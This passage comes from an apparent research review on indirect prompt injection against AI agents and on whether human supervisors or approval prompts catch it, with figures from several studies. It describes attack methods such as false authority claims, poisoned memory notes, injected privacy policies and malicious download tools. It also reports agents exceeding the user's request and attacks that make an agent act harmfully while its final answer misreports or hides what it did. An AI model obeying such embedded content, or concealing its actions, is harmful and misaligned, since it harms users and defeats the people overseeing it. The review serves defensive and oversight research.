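The low scores are not very surprising, because Meta trained these classifiers to detect more obvious attacks, and the emails contained none of the usual phrases. Another classifier might be trained to detect claims of authority, but it still could not determine from the email alone whether the agent should act. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian paired each email with two user requests, one asking only for a summary and the other allowing the agent to reply. Replying was wrong under the first request and right under the second,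 whichever version of the email the agent received.

The language models tested often missed this difference. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to about half of the emails. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection, replied to more than 85%. The claim of authority raised these rates by only three or four percentage points, so the main problem was that the models went beyond the user's request even without that false claim.

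Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, replied to the original emails in under 1% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model rewrite the emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts for each of 150 scenarios, and the attack success rate rose to 96.7%. The second copy could read the agent's system prompt and learn from detailed feedback, which few real attackers can do, but its first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases.

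No people took part in these experiments, and a supervisor has one advantage over a classifier because they know what they have authorised. If an email falsely states that a clerk has already agreed to a payment, the clerk should recognise the lie when they read it. The advantage is much smaller when the statement concerns someone else. If an invoice says that the supplier has changed banks, the clerk can't tell whether this is true by reading it more carefully. They would have to telephone the supplier on a number they already had.

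A message can also mix requests the user has authorised with requests they have not. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for an internal task that the agent could do, such as updating a tracker, and for a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. The colleague was not trying to deceive anyone, and both requests would probably look routine to a supervisor skimming the email. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 did so 34% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 6% of the time. When the user explicitly stated that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

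### What no fixed rule can separate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go on to argue that no fixed rule can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, a request to pay is honest, and in the other, an attacker has produced the same message. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must have the same chance of paying in both. If that chance is *p*, then:

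*chance of paying the attacker = p*

*chance of refusing the honest request = 1 − p*

The probabilities of the two mistakes always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. An agent that never pays is safe but useless, and always paying helps the attacker as well as the user. A supervisor who sees only the same message faces the same tradeoff.

The proof does not show that such a pair of situations exists in every application. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that this depends on what the agent can verify, and that it can sometimes tell the two situations apart by asking the user or checking a reliable record. For instance, if the department keeps a list of bank details that its managers have confirmed, the agent can use it to distinguish the honest invoice from the fraudulent one. The title's claim that agents may *always* fall for prompt injections is best read as a prediction that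 some claims will remain impossible to check.

An attacker can also steer an agent without giving it instructions. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that false, biased or misleading information is enough, and that defences designed to find hidden commands will miss it. An agent comparing suppliers might read an invented report that one of them is about to go bankrupt and recommend another. Schlichtkrull treats this as a separate attack from prompt injection because the text doesn't tell the model to do anything. Both are difficult for the supervisor in the same way, since finding the passage doesn't help unless they also know that it is false.

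### Content that takes effect later

Supervisors usually concentrate on the task in front of them, but some agents save notes or past conversations and add them to the context of a later session. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* reports that Google DeepMind researchers list memory among six targets for hostile content. The other five are perception, reasoning, action, the interaction between agents, and the human supervisor.

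Imagine that the invoice agent reads a false change of bank details on Monday and saves it as a note about the supplier. The clerk sees nothing wrong because the agent hasn't made a payment yet. On Thursday, a colleague asks the agent to pay everything that is due. The agent opens no suspicious attachment that day, but it retrieves the note and uses the attacker's account number. If the colleague checked the context, they would find the note, which looks like the department's own record, but not the invoice it came from.

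Deleting all history after every session would prevent this, but history also helps agents understand what they may do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle certain requests from another person, who then asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the improper request 29.9% of the time. After one to ten legitimate requests, it did so 7.0% of the time. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Because agents rely on history, someone who influences the early exchanges might lead the agent to accept more later on, a future risk that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe but did not test.

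Web pages and shared files can also contain an instruction for a long time before an agent reads it. Khodayari and colleagues looked for archived copies of pages where they had found embedded instructions. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an instruction. A supervisor who watches for recent changes to a source would miss many of these instructions.

### Attacks that leave no sign in the final answer

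A supervisor who can't read the sources might hope to notice an attack in the agent's final answer. Dziemian and colleagues observe that users often read only this part of the agent's work. The competition they reported in March 2026 tested whether an attacker could make the agent cause harm while keeping any sign of the attack out of that answer.

Gray Swan organised the competition with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and with government AI institutes in the UK and the US. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants, who attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used ordinary tools in 18 scenarios, wrote software in 15, and operated a graphical interface in 8.

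Each scenario began with a user's harmless request and gave the participant control over part of one outside source, such as an email, a web page or a file. In one scenario, the user asked whether any emails were urgent. The participant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would then receive a sensible list of emails and might learn about the deadline only after missing it. In another, the user asked the agent to post a five-star review, and the attack succeeded if the agent posted a one-star review but reported that it had done as asked.

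A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the final answer for signs of the attack and, in some scenarios, for whether it misled the user about what the agent had done. An attack had to pass both checks in 32 of the competition's 41 scenarios, only the action check in seven, and only the answer check in two.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about 3.2%. The rate was 4.8% for agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% for those that operated a graphical interface, and 2.5% for coding agents. These figures leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed in its answer. The table shows the rate of all harmful actions and the success rate for four models, as percentages. The rates for all harmful actions are approximate and come from dividing the success rate by the share of harmful actions that also passed the check on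 the answer.

| Model | Attempts that caused the harmful action | Share of those that also passed the check on the answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 53 | 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.1 | 41.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 0.5 |

When an attack made Gemini 2.5 Pro do something harmful, the answer passed the check slightly more than half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, it passed in fewer than a quarter of cases, so a careful reader would have had a better chance of noticing the harmful action. Attacks succeeded about 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus, partly because Gemini was about eight times as likely to carry out the harmful action and partly because its answers passed the check more often.

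A language model judged the answers in the competition, so the results don't measure how often people are fooled. A busy supervisor might overlook a sign that the judge noticed. But participants had more information than most attackers would, since they could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Several of the models tested now have successors.

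The agent's reasoning might contain clues that its answer lacks. But Dziemian and colleagues note that leading AI companies typically don't show users the raw reasoning, and that it is long and complicated where it is available. Reading it would require much of the work that the short answer was meant to save.

### Attacks that a person could see

Some embedded instructions are visible on the screen. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests such attacks in 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. The instructions appear in pop-ups, chat messages and emails while the agent does an ordinary task, such as finding a product or summarising the news. The attacks include attempts to steal private files and change data on the user's computer.

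Agents with control of the whole computer carried out the attack in up to 51% of cases on a single platform, and browser-only agents did so in up to 100%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Cao and colleagues describe the attacks as "typically easy for humans to detect", but they assume that the user hands over the task and does not watch, so the supervisor in these tests does not see the instruction.

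Agents that work from screenshots are an exception to the argument that supervisors cannot see embedded instructions. The person and the model have nearly the same view of a page, so an instruction hidden from one is more likely to be hidden from the other. Someone watching such an agent might well notice a pop-up that asks for bank details and stop the task. Cao and colleagues did not test this with human participants, though, and the attacks probably varied in how easy they were to spot.

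One of their comparisons suggests that the attacks a model is most likely to follow may also be among the harder ones to notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked only for a summary. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the attacker's task resembled the user's. One more reply doesn't look out of place to a supervisor when the agent is already writing replies.

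Watching a short task also takes much less effort than reading everything afterwards. A supervisor can follow a ten-minute booking on the screen, which may be worthwhile when the agent has access to a bank account. This would not work for an agent that reads 40 pages in the background, because there would be little on the screen to watch.

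## Do people who supervise agents notice when something is wrong?

Supervisors may not see an embedded instruction, but its effects are sometimes visible to them, for example as an odd recommendation or a total that doesn't add up. Experiments suggest that most people miss such signs unless told to look for them. But the tasks in these experiments varied widely, and not all of them involved prompt injection.

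### The HAT-Lab experiment

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 303 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace in which each participant has a role, such as project manager, and works with an agent under attack. Participants did three of nine tasks in about 40 minutes. The researchers told them only afterwards that the study was about security.

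Five of the nine tasks used indirect prompt injection. In one, the participant asked the agent to choose the best candidate from several CVs, one of which contained an instruction invisible to anyone opening the file. In another, the agent scored a patient's depression questionnaire and reported a dangerously high risk for someone who was not severely depressed. The other four tasks involved the agent's memory or the description of one of its tools, and some would also count as indirect injection under NIST's definition. In the email task, for instance, an attacker's message made the agent send out private information and then delete the evidence.

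For each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, and asked participants who gave either answer to describe what they had seen. They also divided participants into three groups that received different warnings. The first saw a single notice at the start, the second saw a reminder beside every response, and the third received an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output.

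| Warning | People | Tasks in which they noticed something | All (%) | Technical experts (%) | Others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 183 | 47 of 549 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Reminder beside every response | 60 | 36 of 180 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| Alert that interrupted the work | 60 | 45 of 180 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 26.5 |

The percentages appear to be shares of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe them as shares of participants. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of 549 tasks does, and other figures in the paper also fit this reading. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

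The group sizes are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their results table lists 183, 60 and 60, and they don't explain the difference. We need random assignment to attribute the rise from 8.6% to 25.0% to the warnings, so this discrepancy makes that comparison less reliable. The overall rate of 14.1% doesn't depend on who was in which group.

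Only 2.7% of those who saw the single notice correctly identified the attack. Supervisors don't have to identify an attack to stop it, since a clerk who finds an account number suspicious can stop the payment without knowing how the number got there. But the 8.6% includes people who were merely unsure or who noticed something unrelated. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often people would have reported something unusual when nothing was wrong.

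HAT-Lab also measured whether participants noticed attacks, not whether they blocked them. A participant could find the ranking of candidates odd and still submit it. In the earlier illustration, one message in 10,000 would do harm if nobody supervised the agent. If supervisors stopped every attack they noticed, one who notices 8.6% of attacks would reduce that to about one in 10,900, and one who notices 25% would reduce it to about one in 13,300.

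### Attention on the task

Technical experts noticed problems less often than other participants under all three warnings. The difference was largest in a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package. Among participants who had seen only the opening notice, none of the experts reported anything unusual, compared with 8.1% of the non-experts.

Li and colleagues attribute the low rates overall to what they call task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on the work that they have no attention left for security. One IT professional said they had missed any risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". Only 24% of the first group noticed the opening notice. In Li and colleagues' account, experts have a further weakness because they use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and, when it is good, assume that the agent reached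 it properly.

This explanation is plausible, but the gap between experts and others is small. Under the opening notice, experts noticed the attack in 14 of 207 tasks and others in 33 of 342, a difference that chance could easily produce. The safer conclusion is that technical knowledge did not help. People with a master's degree or doctorate also noticed a smaller share of attacks (4.6%) than people with less education (10.7%).

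Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems made almost no difference either. Those with high confidence noticed 8.0% of attacks and those with low confidence 8.9%. People who trusted the agent less during the task noticed far more (23.2% against 7.0%), but they reported their trust after the task, and someone who had just seen the agent do something strange would naturally trust it less.

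The interrupting alert helped most when the output was easy to check. With the alert, the share of people who noticed something wrong rose from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task, where the sign of the attack was an odd spelling, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. These figures are rough because the alert group had about 20 people per task, so 15% is three people. To show such an alert, a real application would first have to detect the injection, and if it could do that reliably, it could block the action without asking anyone.

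Participants who missed the attack often trusted AI agents more after the experiment than before it, and the increase was larger among those who had seen reminders or alerts. Some said the warnings made the system seem well protected.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the routine part of a job turns the worker into a supervisor and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later research found that people monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable.

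For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One user checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another let a coding agent run in the background while watching YouTube. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

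If the invoice agent has processed 500 honest invoices without an error, that is only weak evidence that it will handle a malicious one correctly, because an attacker writes an invoice specifically to make the agent fail. The clerk still has some reason to check less, since checking the next invoice will probably turn up nothing and the clerk has other work to do.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect, meaning one that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident in their review. Some found evidence of a defect but misread it. Nobody attacked this agent, but a successful injection can look very much like a silent defect, especially if the attacker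 keeps any trace of it out of the final answer.

### An instruction in the fine print

Embedded instructions can also appear on the screen, in text that people rarely read. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 39 everyday tasks from real websites, such as looking up a flight, and made six hostile versions of each page, 234 in all. In one version, a privacy policy popped up before the user could finish. It contained an instruction to supply personal data that the task did not require and a false reason for collecting it.

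Six agents attempted all the tasks. The privacy-policy attack succeeded in 18% of cases against OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from early 2025, and in 74% against an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old. Operator's rate was low partly because it often stopped, and it finished fewer than half of these tasks.

Chen and colleagues also gave the tasks to 39 people, who did six each. Although the researchers had asked them to avoid privacy violations, 38 accepted the malicious policy and 35 then entered the inappropriate data, so people did worse than any of the agents.

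Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight offers limited protection, but their participants filled in the forms themselves and never saw an agent's work. The result does show that an instruction can be in plain view without anyone reading it, though this is to be expected with a privacy policy. A supervisor who would accept the policy when working alone seems unlikely to object when an agent accepts it. The study's other comparisons with people are harder to use because the text and the table give different figures. For forms with a paid subscription already switched on, the human failure rate is 35.9% in one and 76.9% in the other.

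### Watching Operator on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had people supervise agents, but the threat was dark patterns rather than prompt injection. A dark pattern is an interface design that manipulates the person using it, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Like an indirect injection, it reaches the agent through content that an outsider controls, but it works through the design of the page and need not give the model an instruction.

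The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, and did not know the study was about dark patterns. When overseeing, participants watched a recording of Operator at work. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

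Tang and colleagues write that participants were less likely to fall for the dark pattern under oversight in 14 of 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four where everyone had already avoided it, and a decline in two. Operator probably accounts for much of the improvement. In an earlier test without people, it had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns, so a supervisor watching one of those tasks only had to let the recording run.

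In the other five tasks, Operator had stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so more depended on the supervisor. Those tasks had the lowest avoidance rates under oversight.

| What the website did | Avoided it alone (%) | Avoided it while overseeing Operator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Used confusing wording to obtain consent | 45.5 | 81.8 |
| Selected a harmful option in advance | 33.3 | 80.0 |
| Pressed the user to disclose information | 25.0 | 50.0 |
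| Disguised relevant information | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Made registration look compulsory | 40.0 | 25.0 |

Each figure comes from about 11 people, so one person can change it by nine percentage points. Even so, people did better supervising an agent than working alone in four of these five tasks, which is the most favourable evidence for supervision in any of these experiments. Tang and colleagues explain that participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This means they could avoid the manipulation without recognising it.

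Stopping whenever something looks odd might also work against prompt injection, but only if the supervisor sees something odd. Participants tended to look only where Operator was working. They reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 also said they had to guess why Operator made its choices.

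### When people know that they should check

Most of these participants were trying to complete a task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) instead asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's proposed actions and approve or deny each one. Their study measured whether people decided to block an action, which HAT-Lab did not measure.

In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

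Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. Those who saw a conventional approval prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. Another group, who saw the user's original restriction and an account of how the file was created, approved 24.2% of the unsafe actions and 85.8% of the legitimate ones. Their typical decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the first group.

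People can therefore stop many harmful actions when they know it is their job to check and can see the relevant facts. But half of the requests were unsafe, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned to expect them, while a real supervisor might see hundreds of legitimate requests for each unsafe one. Sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes. Anthropic's test of manual review, described in the next section, provides some evidence on whether people keep checking over longer periods.

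*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people find errors in the record of an agent's work. According to Hossain and colleagues, one display helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

### Participants with little to lose

One objection is that these participants had no reason to care. The people in HAT-Lab earned €9 an hour for choosing between candidates they would never work with. Those in the fine-print study were paid $3 to enter an invented person's details. A clerk who could lose their job over a fraudulent payment might check much more carefully.

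The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues support this objection to some extent. People said that they checked important work more closely and let unimportant work through. HAT-Lab may be only weak evidence against the objection. Its participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, in the sample questionnaire that Li and colleagues publish, the question about severity comes after a sentence that reveals the attack. If the medical task used the same format, participants rated the attack after learning about it, so the rating is a poor measure of how much they cared while they were working.

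People are also likely to be less careful at work than they were in the laboratory. The clerk in the invoice example may have used the agent every day for a year without seeing an attack, while every task in HAT-Lab contained one. The same interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, as people in an accounts department often are at the end of the month.

We don't know which of these effects is larger, so we can't assume that office workers notice 8.6% of attacks. The broader pattern is more likely to apply to them, since people in several quite different experiments missed problems that nothing drew their attention to. But supervisors of newer agents might notice more, because HAT-Lab ran on GPT-4o, and in Gray Swan's later competition the better models more often left signs of an attack in their final answers.

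### No experiment with typed attacks

None of these experiments included an attack that someone typed to the agent, so they show that supervisors often miss the effects of embedded instructions, but not that they would do better with typed ones. No published experiment appears to have compared the two under the same supervision. The claim that supervisors do better with typed attacks still rests on the argument about what a person can see before the agent acts.

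A direct test would use the same agent, the same harmful action and the same screen, and change only where the instruction came from. It would also include tasks without an attack, to measure false alarms, and record both whether people noticed something wrong and whether they stopped the agent.

The typed half of the experiment would be difficult to design. If participants wrote the malicious request themselves, they would already know about it, so the experiment would only test whether they recognise their own words. A fairer version might ask them to paste in a customer's message, or to supervise a shared agent while a colleague types. Both count as direct injection, but the supervisor has not written the text, so the advantage over embedded instructions could be much smaller than for a clerk who types every request.

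## Can approving each action make up for not seeing the instruction?

Supporters of supervision could concede that people rarely find embedded instructions but argue that they don't need to. An instruction in an invoice does harm only when the agent acts on it, by editing the supplier's record or sending the payment. If the software asks the clerk for approval before the agent does either, the clerk can refuse without knowing that the invoice contained an instruction.

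This is a good argument because approving each action reduces the clerk's job from reading everything the agent reads to checking a few proposed actions. An approval prompt also automatically meets two of the four conditions for effective supervision, since the software waits for an answer and does nothing if the answer is no. If people answered these prompts well, it would matter much less whether an instruction was typed or embedded. How well approval works depends on what the prompt shows, which actions trigger one, and how carefully people answer.

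### How approval prompts work

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. When the model proposes a command, the surrounding software checks it against a list of rules. If a rule allows the command, the software runs it immediately. Otherwise it shows the command to the supervisor and waits. The supervisor can usually allow it once, allow it and similar commands from then on, or refuse it. After a refusal, the model may try something else.

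According to Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code then asked by default before every shell command and file change, so a user could not start a large task and walk away.

Other agents ask less consistently. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The ordinary ChatGPT chat asked before every action that its permission settings covered. Claude's chatbot also asked by default, but sometimes a model made the decision without telling the user. The chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen the setting "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no approval settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, while the chat version needed permission to do so.

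With a browser agent like that, supervision mostly means watching the agent's pages and clicks on the screen and interrupting if something looks wrong. The supervisor sees more than an approval prompt would show, including the page the agent is working on. But the agent doesn't wait for approval, so it may send an email before the supervisor reacts. Some agents combine the two methods. OpenAI's Operator, for example, stopped at certain steps to ask for confirmation.

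In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched their coding agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### What the prompt leaves out

An approval prompt usually shows an action but not what caused it, so the clerk may not be able to tell which of the day's invoices led to a request to change an account number. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed that knowing the cause makes a difference.

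With coding agents, even the action can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). An approval prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script is short and looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

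*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. An outsider's software package includes testing instructions that tell the agent to download some files first. The download tool is malicious and sends out the user's data. A supervisor who has asked for the tests would see a request for a download that the tests appear to need.

Other actions are clearly wrong whatever prompted them, such as sending a file of passwords to an unknown website when the user asked the agent to fix a bug. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses this reasoning to justify an automated reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read. An attacker's text in those documents therefore can't influence the reviewer directly. The same reasoning helps a human supervisor only when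 an action plainly doesn't belong to the task. Updating a supplier's record might well be part of processing invoices, so the supervisor can't tell from the action alone whether it's wrong.

### Actions that run without a prompt

Approval prompts can only stop actions that trigger them, and developers generally exempt actions that seem harmless, such as reading a file. Users prefer this too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only.

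Reading changes nothing on the user's computer, but it is how an embedded instruction gets into the agent's context. Reading can also leak private data, because the agent opens a web page by sending a request to the server that hosts it, and that request can carry the data to whoever runs the server. If the software treats opening a page as reading, it may send the data without asking the user for approval. The next section describes an attack of this kind on an agent called Manus.

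Claude Code's newer automatic setting also lets the agent edit files in the project folder without review, because developers can normally inspect and undo such changes. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but if a later command runs an edited file, a person who approves that command also approves an edit they may never have seen.

Many users add their own exemptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing anything. The paper also reports that 62% of users had switched off approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

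When approval prompts do appear, people seem least careful with some of the actions most relevant to indirect injection. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action. The share who said they often approved an action without close review was highest for access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). But an agent with internet access can both pick up an attacker's instruction and send data to the attacker.

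### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that using an agent to save time made little sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

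The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are safe. If 98 of every 100 proposed commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, but so might someone who hardly read them. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because newer models may propose fewer commands that users object to. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

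Users' own accounts partly support that reading. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the true proportion of careless users could be higher.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how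 often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. HAT-Lab's technical experts did no better than other participants.

### Anthropic's test of human review

To find out how well people review prompts, a researcher has to show them a dangerous command. Anthropic did this with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

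Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, a setting in which a language-model classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

Anthropic's account confirms the numbers reported in the press. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some press coverage called the commands disguised, but Anthropic calls them clearly dangerous, which makes the testers' result look worse.

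The decline during a session fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed.

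| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, people caught about 5%, below their overall rate. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve each command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

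Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the article announcing auto mode as the new default. It did not publish the list of commands or say how many harmless ones each side refused during the study. A reviewer that blocks too much can score well if only dangerous commands are counted. But in an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so excessive blocking probably doesn't explain the result.

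The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. That may have made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have had the opposite effect.

The test also didn't involve prompt injection. Anthropic lists three other reasons an agent might propose something dangerous: excessive initiative, an honest mistake, and harmful aims. The testers' result should apply reasonably well to an injection that produces an obviously dangerous command. But an attacker who knows the user's task could choose an action that fits it, and both people and classifiers might be worse at catching that.

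Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", though its later study suggests that careful review may be uncommon.

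### A test with real injections

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test auto mode against indirect injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. Even without the classifier, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had very little to stop.

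The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative about reviewing actions. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol without restrictions, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% when its automatic reviewer was on. If the reviewer accounts for the whole difference, it stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is worse than the 89% that Anthropic's classifier achieved on dangerous commands, but the products and attacks differ, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

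No human reviewers took part in this test, so it can't show whether a person would have caught the same attacks. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve a constant stream of actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists injection.

Most users of Claude Code may soon have little to approve. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November, according to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Claude can still ask the user about an action that auto mode's classifier has blocked, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

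### How many harmful commands would get through?

The catch rates are easier to compare in an example. Suppose that agents read 1,000 documents that each contain an attacker's instruction, and that they follow 2% of them. This is close to the 2.1% of attempts that caused a harmful action with Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's later competition. Each time, the agent proposes one harmful command:

*1,000 documents × 2% = 20 harmful commands*

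*20 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 17 get past a human reviewer*

*20 × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 2 get past the classifier*

Without review, all 20 would run. Human approval at the rate in Anthropic's test would prevent about three of them, and the classifier would prevent about 18.

The calculation assumes that every harmful command triggers a review, that refusing the command prevents all the harm, and that reviewers catch commands caused by injections as often as they caught those in Anthropic's test. The last assumption is the most doubtful. The next table shows how the result changes with catch rates from other settings, including an experiment by Yan (described below) in which the unwanted actions were much milder.

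| Who reviews the action | Share stopped (%) | Number of 20 that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 19 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6 | 17 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17 | 17 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with a short description | 45.0 | 11 |
| Yan's participants approving every action | 59.6 | 8 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the relevant history | 75.8 | 5 |
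| Anthropic's classifier | 89 | 2 |

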